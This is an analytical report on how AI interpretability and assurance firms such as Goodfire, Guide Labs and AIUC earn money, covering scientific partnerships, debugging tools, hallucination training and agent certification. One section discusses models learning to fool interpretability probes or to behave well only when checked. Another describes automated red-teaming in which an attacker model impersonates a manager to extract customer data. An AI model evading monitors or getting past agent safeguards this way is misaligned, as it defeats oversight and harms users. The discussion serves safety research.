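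Features that match established biology are good evidence that the method works, but a drug company can do little with them. Arc's scientists worked closely with Goodfire's, and neither organisation has said that it paid the other. The work looks like joint research that gave Goodfire a reputation in biology.

Goodfire worked with the Mayo Clinic, using Evo 2 to study genetic variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from the usual sequence. Doctors look these up in ClinVar, a public database of about 4.2 million variants, but about 2 million of them are listed only as having an uncertain effect. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that a probe on Evo 2 separated harmful variants from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.997, on more than 830,000 variants. Some of these variants are easy to classify because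 certain types are nearly always harmful. But Goodfire reports that the probe also beat existing methods when it compared them separately for each type of variant.

Goodfire explained predictions by running other probes on the normal and the altered sequence. These probes detect known elements, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins genetic messages. The difference between the two sets of readings suggests what the variant disrupts, and a language model turns that difference into a paragraph for a scientist. Another language model gave 154 of these explanations an average grade of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes. Goodfire has not reported grades from doctors. The probes can recognise only mechanisms that biologists have already described, so this method is better suited to diagnosis than to discovering new mechanisms.

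Goodfire gave the results away. Pearce and colleagues' *EVEE* (2026) is a dataset with a harm score and about 4,900 other probe readings for every variant, and a free website displays them. Charging for a similar service would be hard in any case, because universities and research institutes also build such tools. Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* describes popEVE, a model that led to a diagnosis in about a third of a group of patients with severe developmental disorders. Its developers are now trying to bring it into clinical use.

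Mayo doesn't look like an ordinary paying customer either. According to Goodfire's announcement of the collaboration, Mayo "has a financial interest in the technology" and will spend any revenue it receives on its charitable mission. The interest could be shares, a royalty or something else. Mayo Clinic used nearly the same words about another AI project, so the disclosure is probably standard. It suggests that Mayo hopes to earn money from the work, though it could also have paid a fee.

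The materials project came closest to improving a product. Radical AI, which designs materials with AI and makes them in robotic labs, wanted semiconductors with a band gap of 4–6 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Radical AI used MatterGen, a model that turns random noise into a crystal structure in many small steps. Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* describes a probe that predicts the final band gap from the model's activations at each step. The program accepts a step that moves the prediction closer to the target range and usually rejects one that moves it much further away.

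The new method produced 27–30% more candidates that had the right band gap and were also stable, new and different from each other. The starting rate was low, and Goodfire gives it as 6.5% in one place and about 10% in another. At 6.5%, 1,000 attempts yield 65 usable candidates, while the new method yields about 84.

Radical AI could also have got 84 candidates by running the old method about 1,290 times, so the improvement saves generating and checking about 290 structures. That's very little work if a fast model does the checking, but a lot if each check needs a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes days. All the results so far come from calculation, and Goodfire doesn't report that anyone has made one of the new materials.

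Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* notes that Radical AI had raised $55 million, so it could afford a research contract. The announcement gives no price.

| Partner | Scientific result | Evidence of payment to Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prima Mente | Proposed Alzheimer's biomarkers, tested on 25 people | Goodfire calls it a customer story, without a price |
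| Arc Institute | Features in Evo 2 that match known biology | None |
| Mayo Clinic | Predictions and explanations for 4.2 million variants, released free | None, and Mayo may share in any revenue |
| Radical AI | 27–30% more viable candidates, by calculation | None |

### Fee, licence, milestone or share

Because the partners have published no contract terms, nobody outside can tell how Goodfire earns money from science, if it does. A firm in its position has several options:

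| Payment | When the money comes | What the firm risks | Capital it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project fee | During the project or soon after | Underestimating the work | Little |
| Software licence | Every year, while the customer still uses the tools | Customers who train a model once and then leave | Enough to build and support the software |
| Milestone payments | When a result passes an agreed test, often years later | A result that fails, or a customer who stops the programme | Enough to cover salaries in the meantime |
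| Share in a discovery | After a product reaches the market | Failure at any stage, or a competitor with a better product | Enough for many projects, since most will fail |
| Own product | After clinical studies and clearance | The same, plus the cost of the studies | Much more than for any of the others |

Suppose a customer offers a choice between $1 million now and a 5% share in a future blood test. The test has a 10% chance of reaching the market, and if it does, it will be worth $200 million in eight years. The share would then pay $10 million. Ten per cent of $10 million is $1 million, so the two offers look equal. But the firm has to wait, and its investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime:

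**value today = chance of success × payment ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years**

If investors want 12% a year, the share is worth 0.1 × $10 million ÷ 1.12⁸, or about $400,000. The firm should take the fee unless it thinks the chance of success is at least 25% or can negotiate a share of more than 12%.

A milestone payment comes sooner. If the biomarker had a 40% chance of holding up in a larger group, the customer's promise to pay $1 million in two years if it did would be worth about $320,000 today. The milestone and the 5% share together would still be worth less than the fee.

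The fee also pays current salaries. If the project takes four researchers half a year at $300,000 a year each, plus $100,000 of computing, it costs $700,000. The firm makes a gross profit of $300,000 if it takes the fee, but will probably never recover any of the $700,000 if it takes the share. Spreading the risk over ten such projects would cost $7 million and still leave a 35% chance that all ten failed.

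Goodfire has raised enough money to bear that risk better than most of its competitors. Its investors might prefer shares, since one successful test could matter more to them than years of small fees. Goodfire's researchers might also be able to tell, by examining a model's internals, which findings are likely to hold up, and so choose better shares than an outsider would. But the customer also knows its own project well, and is most likely to offer a share instead of cash when it doubts the project or has run out of money.

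A share in a discovery is also worth little if anyone can use the discovery for free. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a natural relationship between a substance in the blood and a patient's condition cannot be patented on its own. Now that Goodfire has published the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's, another company could look for the same link in its own samples. Most of the value would lie in things that are harder to copy, such as the data and clinical studies, which belong to Prima Mente.

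Developing a test alone would be the slowest option. C2N Diagnostics received its first seed money from the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation in 2008, and the FDA cleared its PrecivityAD2 test in August 2026, according to the foundation's *FDA Clearance of C2N Diagnostics' PrecivityAD2 Blood Test Advances Precision Medicine* (2026). One of the foundation's programmes alone invested $7 million. A newcomer could be faster because C2N started when the science was young, but even half of C2N's 18 years is a long time for a venture-backed company. An interpretability firm would also need doctors, regulatory staff and a blood laboratory, which it doesn't have.

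### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, thinks customers should buy a model that is interpretable from the start instead of hiring someone to examine one afterwards. It sells online access to its models and raised a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital.

Guide Labs' main model, Steerling-8B, writes text. According to *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has to pass its calculations through a layer of concepts. Guide Labs labelled about 33,000 of these in advance, and the model formed about 100,000 more during training. Each concept raises or lowers the score of every possible next word, so a user can see exactly how much a concept such as "marine life" contributed and can turn it up or down. Whatever doesn't fit any concept goes through a separate path. Concepts account for over 84% of the contributions, though people still have to work out what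 many of the unlabelled ones mean.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that, despite these constraints, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Some of the gap is probably due to the smaller amount of training, so making the model interpretable may have lowered its score by less than 10%.

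A small company can afford to train such a model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 8.4 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens need about 7 × 10²² operations. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the final run costs about $120,000. Failed experiments and salaries would cost far more. The company would also have to train a new model whenever customers expected better performance, whereas Goodfire can leave that expense to the model's owner.

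Guide Labs' sales are at an early stage. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a chatbot based on Steerling-8B that shows which concepts lie behind each part of an answer. The chatbot was an invitation-only research preview. The announcement named no paying customers, and Guide Labs was looking for companies to develop products with.

Guide Labs' closest tie to the drug industry is a joint project with three Genentech researchers, which it describes in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*. When a liver receives a drug, some cells of a given type respond and others don't. The researchers built a model of gene activity with a layer of adjustable concepts, including the drug's effect, and used it to predict what the unresponsive cells would look like if they did respond. The training data included no examples of this cell type responding, yet the predictions came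 close to real cells that had responded to a high dose. A drug company might pay for a tool that lets it skip such experiments, but Guide Labs describes a collaboration and doesn't mention a fee.

An independent test of Steerling-8B was less encouraging. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved patients in danger. It detected 35% of the dangerous cases, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary open-weight model of about the same size, detected 45%. Adjusting the concepts most closely linked to danger corrected 17 of 85 missed cases but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Adjusting random concepts did about as well.

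This wasn't quite a fair comparison. Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, but in February, the month before Basu and colleagues published, Guide Labs had released only a base model, which lacks that training. The failed adjustments are more worrying for Guide Labs, because it sells control over concepts.

### Explanation or accuracy

Prima Mente is the best example of a customer that wanted an explanation of its model's predictions. The model was already accurate, and the company sought help to choose experiments and move towards FDA approval. Suppose testing one candidate biomarker in the lab costs $20,000 and one candidate in 100 is real. The company would spend an average of $2 million to find a real one. If interpretability narrowed the list so that one in 20 was real, the average would fall to $400,000, and the explanation would be worth up to $1.6 million for each real biomarker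 found.

Radical AI's chief executive, Joseph Krause, also said that it is critical to understand why an AI recommends a structure before sending it to the lab. But the partnership's published result was a higher yield of candidates, and Radical AI could use the method without learning anything more about materials.

Regulation may make explanations more valuable. Basu and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice malfunctions, and the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on medical software, under which doctors should be able to tell when a model is wrong. Y Combinator's *Guide Labs* makes a similar argument about medicine, lending and drug discovery, where experts want to know why a model reached its answer. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the seller. A company could satisfy some of these rules with good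 documentation and error rates, without explaining the model's internal workings.

The triage study suggests that a model's internal signals are more useful for detecting dangerous cases than for correcting its answers. A probe on Qwen's activations separated dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98, although the model itself missed more than half of the dangerous ones. The best attempt to correct the model's answers using such signals fixed only 24% of the missed cases. A hospital would do better to use the probe as an alarm and ignore the model's written answer, but it would then be paying for accuracy rather than explanation.

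In blood testing, too, a company has to show above all that its test agrees with brain scans. Existing Alzheimer's tests measure proteins that doctors already associate with the disease, so their results need no separate explanation. A test based on an opaque model would face more suspicion, so Prima Mente might pay for interpretability once, to get its test accepted.

An interpretability firm may have nothing more to sell a scientific customer after explaining its model. Goodfire reduced a 7-billion-parameter model to 11 measurements that a laptop can combine. If the measurements hold up, its customer Prima Mente can use them without Goodfire's software, and if they don't, Prima Mente has little reason to keep paying. Scientific customers need a new explanation only when they have a new model or question, whereas monitoring customers need the product every day.

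## Debugging tools and research services for companies that train their own models

Companies that regularly train new models keep finding new failures to explain, so they may need an interpretability firm more than once. They include makers of robots, medical software and coding assistants. Some train a model from scratch, and others adapt an open-weight model with their own data. Tests show them that a model fails, but not whether the fault lies in the data, the reward or the network's design.

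Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* illustrates the problem using the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "off". Goodfire argues that a good debugging tool might have helped them trace this impression to a specific change in behaviour and its cause. Smaller companies have the same difficulty tracing such problems and fewer people to investigate them.

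The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes how Goodfire diagnosed a mistake that language models make. They tend to say yes when someone who has had four drinks asks whether to drive everyone home because the others have had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this mistake to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Amplifying the neuron corrected the answer, and Goodfire found no side effects. Balsam calls this kind of adjustment "cheating" because it proves what caused the error but isn't a general way to repair models.

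Goodfire can also look for problems before training by running the training data through the model and recording which concepts become active. Suppose a company's customer-service transcripts strongly activate flattery. Training on them will probably make the model flatter people more, so the company can find the transcripts responsible and either delete them or adjust the reward. Goodfire found that these two remedies worked about equally well and caused about the same amount of unintended harm.

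Some of this work saves money directly. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises probes that detect when a reasoning model has already settled on an answer. Stopping the model at that point can save up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The page also describes a robotics team whose system behaved unstably because of brittle internal features, but it doesn't include the team's name or what it paid.

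### From Ember to research engagements

Goodfire first tried to sell a tool called Ember, which launched in December 2024 and gave developers online access to the internals of two of Meta's Llama models. Goodfire had trained sparse autoencoders on these models and labelled the resulting features. A developer could search for a feature such as "conciseness", or give Ember two sets of conversations to find which features distinguished them. The developer could then turn a feature up or down (known as steering) or use it to classify text.

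Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, lists Ember's prices as $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one. Goodfire also limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the larger model continuously at that limit would have paid about $50,000 a year, and few customers would have spent close to that much.

Steering was also hard to use. Too little had no effect, and too much made the model produce gibberish. Balsam now thinks this was because Goodfire moved the activations in straight lines, whereas many concepts lie along curves. For example, the days of the week form a circle, and a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Goodfire says steering works far better when it follows the curve.

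The public version of Ember covered only the two Llama models, so a company with its own model needed Goodfire's help. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that Goodfire would develop Ember "in partnership with customers" and start research projects with frontier developers. The price of such a research engagement "can easily reach 7 figures", or at least $1 million, according to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. Balsam didn't dispute this when Labenz mentioned seven-figure deals to him, but neither said how many Goodfire had signed.

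Goodfire seems to have found some of these customers by luck, which is a very cheap way to win a large contract but hard to repeat. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* mentions a first wave of "blue-chip customers", a couple of whom discovered the company through its founders' earlier appearance on the podcast.

### What Silico does

Goodfire launched its second tool, Silico, in April 2026, after using an early version for its own research. Balsam describes it as AI that can debug other AI. An investigation goes roughly like this:

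1. The customer connects a model, with its data and code, and asks a question, such as why a robot's movements become unstable.
2. An AI agent suggests explanations and plans experiments to test them. It can divide a large question among several agents.
3. The agents run the experiments on Goodfire's computers or the customer's, using interpretability and training tools.
4. They try to disprove their own findings, then report the results along with the code, so that a person can check them.
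5. The customer's researcher asks for more experiments or changes the model, for instance by removing misleading data or editing its weights.

The agents can work on a big question for a day or two without help. Balsam compares the user to a professor who has a hundred graduate students and must recognise a bad result and know when to drop an idea.

In May 2026, Goodfire's page for Silico, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offered access on request and listed no price. By August, Silico cost $1,000 a month per seat, with half off for the first two months. Goodfire also planned to grant free or extended access to researchers in the life sciences and AI safety. Balsam hoped to lower the price as the agents came to use fewer tokens.

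The fee buys weekly credits, which customers can spend on the agents' tokens or on computing time. Customers who use their own computers pay Goodfire nothing for computing. Balsam said the credits were enough for 5–10 experiments a week, which works out at $23–46 each. He wanted to raise the number of experiments to 10–20 a week within a month or two, but Goodfire would have to halve its cost per experiment to avoid losing money on heavy users. He said Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price".

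Subscribers also get Goodfire's methods, including agent instructions that its researchers wrote by hand and software for examining trillion-parameter models. Balsam says users consistently tell Goodfire that Silico has better research judgement than other tools. He admits that Goodfire still needs a way to measure this, so a buyer has to trust the claim or run the same question through a general coding agent and compare the answers.

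That comparison matters because Silico's agents run only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire therefore depends on the laboratories as suppliers, as Apollo does for Watcher, and a customer could use the laboratories' own coding agents for research instead of Silico.

Silico's early users include Baseten, which also offers Goodfire's monitors, and Prime Intellect, which provides computing for AI training. Baseten used it to study how to shrink the working memory a model needs for long texts, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate the later stages of training. Another user had a model that began to start all its answers with the same token during training, and restored variety by editing the weights instead of repeating the run. Goodfire hasn't said how many seats it has sold.

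### One engagement or 83 seats

A seat at full price brings in $12,000 a year, so Goodfire would have to sell about 83 of them to match the revenue from one $1 million engagement. Matching the profit could take many more, because each seat also uses up tokens and computing. The invented project in the previous section cost $700,000 to supply and earned a $1 million fee, for a gross profit of $300,000. The number of seats that would earn the same depends on what the credits cost Goodfire:

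| Yearly cost of supplying one seat | Gross profit per seat | Seats needed to earn $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $11,000 | $1,000 | 300 |
| $9,000 | $3,000 | 100 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | 50 |
| $3,000 | $9,000 | 34 |

Balsam's remark suggests that Silico was near the top of this table in August, or making a loss.

A firm might still prefer selling seats because it can sell more services only by hiring more staff. Each of the hypothetical projects takes four researchers half a year, so ten projects a year need twenty researchers, and twenty projects need forty. People who can do this work are scarce, and the laboratories want to hire them too. If the firm doubles its seats instead, it can keep roughly the same team of developers. It pays for twice as many tokens, but tokens get cheaper over time, while researchers' salaries rarely fall.

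Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, customers pay extra when they exceed the allotment in their order, so the company doesn't bear the full cost of heavy use. The agreement can also include field engineering and research by Goodfire's staff, which gives customers an option between software access alone and a full engagement.

Labenz asked Balsam whether the tool would undercut the expensive projects. Balsam said Goodfire would keep selling both. He argued that as agents improve, they need more skilled people to direct them, and that Goodfire's researchers are the most skilled in the world at this work. He compared this to software, where he said there were more jobs than before even though coding agents had become very good.

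Silico will probably replace some of Goodfire's easier projects. A company with a single question could buy ten seats for a year for $120,000 and let its own staff try first. Goodfire would lose a $1 million contract if they found the answer, but if they failed, they would understand the problem well enough to hire Goodfire for the hard part. Goodfire's researchers also use Silico, which can reduce the cost of the remaining projects. If four of them could finish the hypothetical project in three months instead of six, its cost would fall from $700,000 to $400,000, and the gross profit would double.

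Projects can also improve the tool. Under the standard terms, Goodfire owns the methods and software it creates while serving a customer, so it can reuse a new type of probe in other projects. Customers own the records of their work in Silico, but Goodfire may use them to train and improve the platform if it doesn't identify the customer or reveal confidential information. These terms are far better for a supplier than OpenAI's sample clauses for outside testers, which allow only non-commercial use, and only with OpenAI's approval. A large customer may negotiate different terms.

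### How Goodfire reduced hallucinations

Companies will pay more for debugging if it leads to a better model. Goodfire's best evidence that debugging can do this is an experiment on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026, all then at Goodfire) describes the experiment, which used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters.

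Training a model to be truthful is hard because someone has to check its claims. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with the correct one, but a long biography may contain dozens of claims that need a web search. Prasad and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web searches to check the claims in a sample of Gemma's answers. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts, so they didn't need to search for every claim.

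One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections. During training, Gemma's reward was this score multiplied by two others, for readability and relevance. The probes can also run when people use the model, and Gemma can then generate 32 versions of a correction, with the probes used to select one.

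The measure was the reduction in hallucinations compared with the original Gemma, on questions that called for long factual answers:

| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
| --- | --- |
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections inserted in its answers | About 31% |
| Trained model, with probes but corrections kept outside its answers | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and the best of 32 corrections inserted | 58% |

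The 58% reduction therefore applies to the whole system. If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained model alone would make about 90 and the full system about 42. Most of the improvement came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, because it then made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. A customer who wanted the full benefit would have to keep running the probes, which suits a firm that sells subscriptions. But the original model achieved about half of the reduction without the new training.

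The system still left many errors uncorrected. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and about 15% of their alarms were wrong. Of the false claims they caught, Gemma corrected 22% and properly withdrew 36%, but mishandled the other 42%. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the experiment partly measured how well Gemma had learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this problem.

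Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or about 90 times as much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for general readers, gives roughly $2,500 for the whole training run, which doesn't match the first figure but is also small. The saving covers only the rewards, not the original labels or the researchers' time, and it is worth $340,000 only to a customer who would otherwise have paid for Gemini. A customer who would otherwise have skipped the training should value the result by what fewer false claims are worth to the business.

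Gemma could also have graded its own corrections in words, which would have been much cheaper than using Gemini. But when the researchers tested this on 256 versions of each correction, choosing with the probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information that it didn't use when grading.

The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original, 63.4 against 63.6, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Gemini rated its answers better 50.9% of the time. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by at most one point. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. That drop is unlikely to be chance if the researchers used all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, yet Goodfire advertises "no degradation in standard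 benchmarks". In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections also made the model's text break down.

Prasad and colleagues tested one fairly small model on one kind of error, so a customer can't assume the same result on its own model. But they compared the versions carefully and published the failures along with the successes, which is better evidence than most AI vendors offer for such claims.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

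In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of data. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang, and Goodfire wants it to learn only the maths. Some safety researchers think Goodfire shouldn't be developing this technique at all.

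Satya Benson's *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, published the same month, objected that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually ruins the tool. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique". They reason that a model may learn to behave well only when someone is checking, and that interpretability might expose this because nobody has trained the model's internals to hide it. Developers lose that check if the model learns to hide what a probe detects, which is the same risk as in Goodfire's experiment with the maths puzzles.

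Goodfire accepts that the simplest method, adjusting the model directly to lower a probe's score, teaches the model to fool the probe. In the hallucination experiment, the probes therefore read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could raise its reward only by writing different words, because changing its own activations alone had no effect on the copy. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen one.

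This is good evidence that the safeguard worked in that experiment, but hallucination is an easy case because a model gains little by hiding its uncertainty about a date from a probe. A model that had learned to deceive its developers would gain more by evading the probe. Text can also fool a frozen probe, as it can any other grader. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

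Goodfire's second proposal is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so if one tool fails on a model, several might. It says any such solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run.

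A comment on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that selecting what a model learns is safe only if developers understand every component, because otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. Developers are still far from understanding every component. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, up from 1.7% in 2023. That is a large improvement, but GPT-2 XL is an early and tiny model, and about 30% of the sample had no single clear meaning.

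Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who had commented on drafts of Goodfire's essay, defended the research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. He pointed out that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and saw no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He was more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model changes, since that could produce a model that no probe can read. He also doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a final test, because he didn't trust any existing lie detector.

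One critic replied that the real problem was the burden of proof. Laboratories will use a technique that seems to cure reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the behaviour, and a firm that sells such a technique should expect this. This is the stronger argument against selling it, although it isn't a reason to stop studying it. Experiments could answer Nanda's questions, but a company with a product to sell has less reason to wait for the results.

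In August, Balsam was more cautious than the essay. He said that models sometimes evade the probe, and that this may depend on model size and the type of training. Goodfire had succeeded with models of up to a trillion parameters, but he thought it would be bad to use current techniques on properties critical to alignment, such as deception. He still rejected a general ban because he saw no way to produce aligned models without shaping their training.

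Training a model on interpretability signals is easy to sell because companies will usually pay more to fix a failure than to diagnose it, and a lasting fix often requires more training. Interpretability helps most where ordinary tests are weak, such as in judging whether a claim is true or whether the model cheated. But safety researchers want to keep signals about truth and cheating out of training so that they can use them to check the finished model.

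Goodfire could avoid much of the dispute by selling only less sensitive repairs. Nanda saw little danger in training a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture. Reducing hallucinations is more sensitive, but a company that adapts a 12-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions has little reason to fear that the model is hiding a plan. The danger grows with the model's ability, but so do the training budget and the fee a supplier can charge.

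For that reason, one of the critics in the discussion of Nanda's post couldn't see how Goodfire's investors expected to make their money back without frontier training. Nanda thought the money might come from scientific discoveries, or from some valuable use that emerged among companies that adapt open-weight models or train their own. He was fairly sure, from talking to Goodfire, that selling the technique to frontier laboratories wasn't its main plan. Nine months later, OpenAI agreed to pay Goodfire to analyse its training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. If that work involved rewarding a model for a probe's score, it would be the use the critics had feared, but it doesn't have to involve that.

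## Testing, certification and insurance

A firm can test a chatbot or agent from outside, by talking to it and watching what it does, so the firm can sell testing to any deployer, including one that rents a closed model. Many buyers want the results mainly to show to someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a client about to sign a contract.

### From a standard to a sale

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, handles most of this process itself. Its founders include Rune Kvist, one of Anthropic's first employees, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly METR's chief operating officer, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

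Certification starts with a standard, which lists what an agent should withstand and which safeguards its maker should have. AIUC wrote its standard, AIUC-1, after consulting about 250 heads of security and risk. The standard covers threats such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions, and has more than 50 controls, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser, 2026). When a company applies for certification, AIUC tests its agent in about 5,000 simulated situations. An outside auditor collects evidence about the company's safeguards and writes a report. Schellman (2026), an accounting firm that specialises in IT audits, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. AIUC issues the certificate and retests the agent every quarter.

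| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from security chiefs | AIUC, presumably with its investors' money |
| Attacking the agent and issuing the certificate | AIUC | The agent's maker |
| Collecting evidence and reporting | Schellman | The agent's maker |
| Relying on the certificate | A client who is considering the agent | Nobody directly, though the maker may raise its prices |
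| Insuring the agent | Insurance companies | The agent's maker or the client, through the premium |

AIUC and Schellman gave no prices when they announced their partnership.

The best-known customer is ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents for customer support and sales. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced that ElevenLabs had earned the certificate and become the first company with a policy based on it. ElevenLabs has annual recurring revenue of over $330 million and doesn't compete to build the most capable general models, so at least one large company outside the frontier laboratories wants this service. AIUC didn't say what ElevenLabs paid.

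ElevenLabs sells to large companies, whose lawyers and security staff can delay a purchase for months. If a certificate let ElevenLabs start a $500,000-a-year contract three months sooner, it would gain $125,000 in sales from that client.

### What a test costs and what it proves

An automated test uses one model to attack the agent and another to grade the result. The attacker might pose as a manager and ask a support agent for a stranger's order history. If the agent refuses, the attacker rephrases the request. The grader then decides whether the agent revealed anything. AIUC uses AI to run and analyse its tests, but people do the final check.

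Companies can buy such attacks as a one-off project, which ends with a list of weaknesses, or as a subscription. The startup SplxAI sold software that repeatedly attacked a customer's chatbots and agents, until the security company Zscaler bought it in November 2025. Gray Swan's Shade does a similar job. A subscription makes sense because the agent keeps changing. Its owner may add a tool, or a laboratory may update the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

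Testing is also cheaper to supply than monitoring. The cost of running a monitor like Apollo's Watcher grows with how much the customer's agents do, while a tester can control costs by choosing how many attacks to run. Suppose each of 5,000 scenarios uses 20,000 tokens, counting the attacker, the agent and the grader, at an average price of $10 per million. One round of tests then costs $1,000. Having people check 5% of the results, at ten minutes each and $100 an hour, adds about $4,200. Four rounds a year cost about $20,700, so a $50,000 annual subscription would have a gross margin of 59%. Checking only 1% of the results would raise the margin to 85%.

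Such low costs will attract competitors. Customers could also run similar attacks on their own systems, so they would be paying in large part for an outsider's name on the report.

A clean result provides less assurance than the number of tests suggests. With no failures in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 5,000 tests, that limit is 0.06%, so an agent that handled 10 million conversations a year could still fail up to about 6,000 times if those conversations were like the tests. The number should be lower because most customers aren't attackers, but real attackers also invent methods that the tests didn't include.

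The certificate may not cover the agent that a client uses. Companies have deployed more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, and a client that connects one to its refund system takes on a risk that others may not have. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify. He advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered. Other testing firms could therefore sell their services to ElevenLabs' clients.

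### Demand from the EU AI Act

A law can create customers for testing who would never have bought it voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act applies most of its duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or control the safety of a medical device. The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

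| Rule | Applies from | Does it require an outside assessor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on social scoring, manipulative techniques and some other uses | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Makers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 | No |
| Users must know when they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry a disclosure | 2 August 2026 | No |
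| Makers of generative systems must mark their output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | No |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027, postponed by 16 months | Only for some biometric systems |
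| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028, postponed by 12 months | Sometimes, depending on the product |

Most of the rules that already bind companies create little work for testers. A company can put a notice on its chatbot, for example, without hiring anyone. The new ban on intimate images is an exception. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the maker of an image generator can break the ban unintentionally if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the safeguards are inadequate. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Although the law doesn't require outside testing, makers therefore have good reason to pay outsiders to try to get past their safeguards.

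Most companies won't need an outside assessor to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, can assess its own system. Makers of regulated products need an assessor only in some cases, and those already allowed to follow official standards instead can still do so. Where the Act requires an assessor, only a body that a national authority has designated can do the work. The Omnibus also lets bodies already designated under product laws assess some high-risk AI for 18 months from July 2026. A startup therefore has a better chance of selling tests and documents to companies that assess their own systems than of becoming an assessor.

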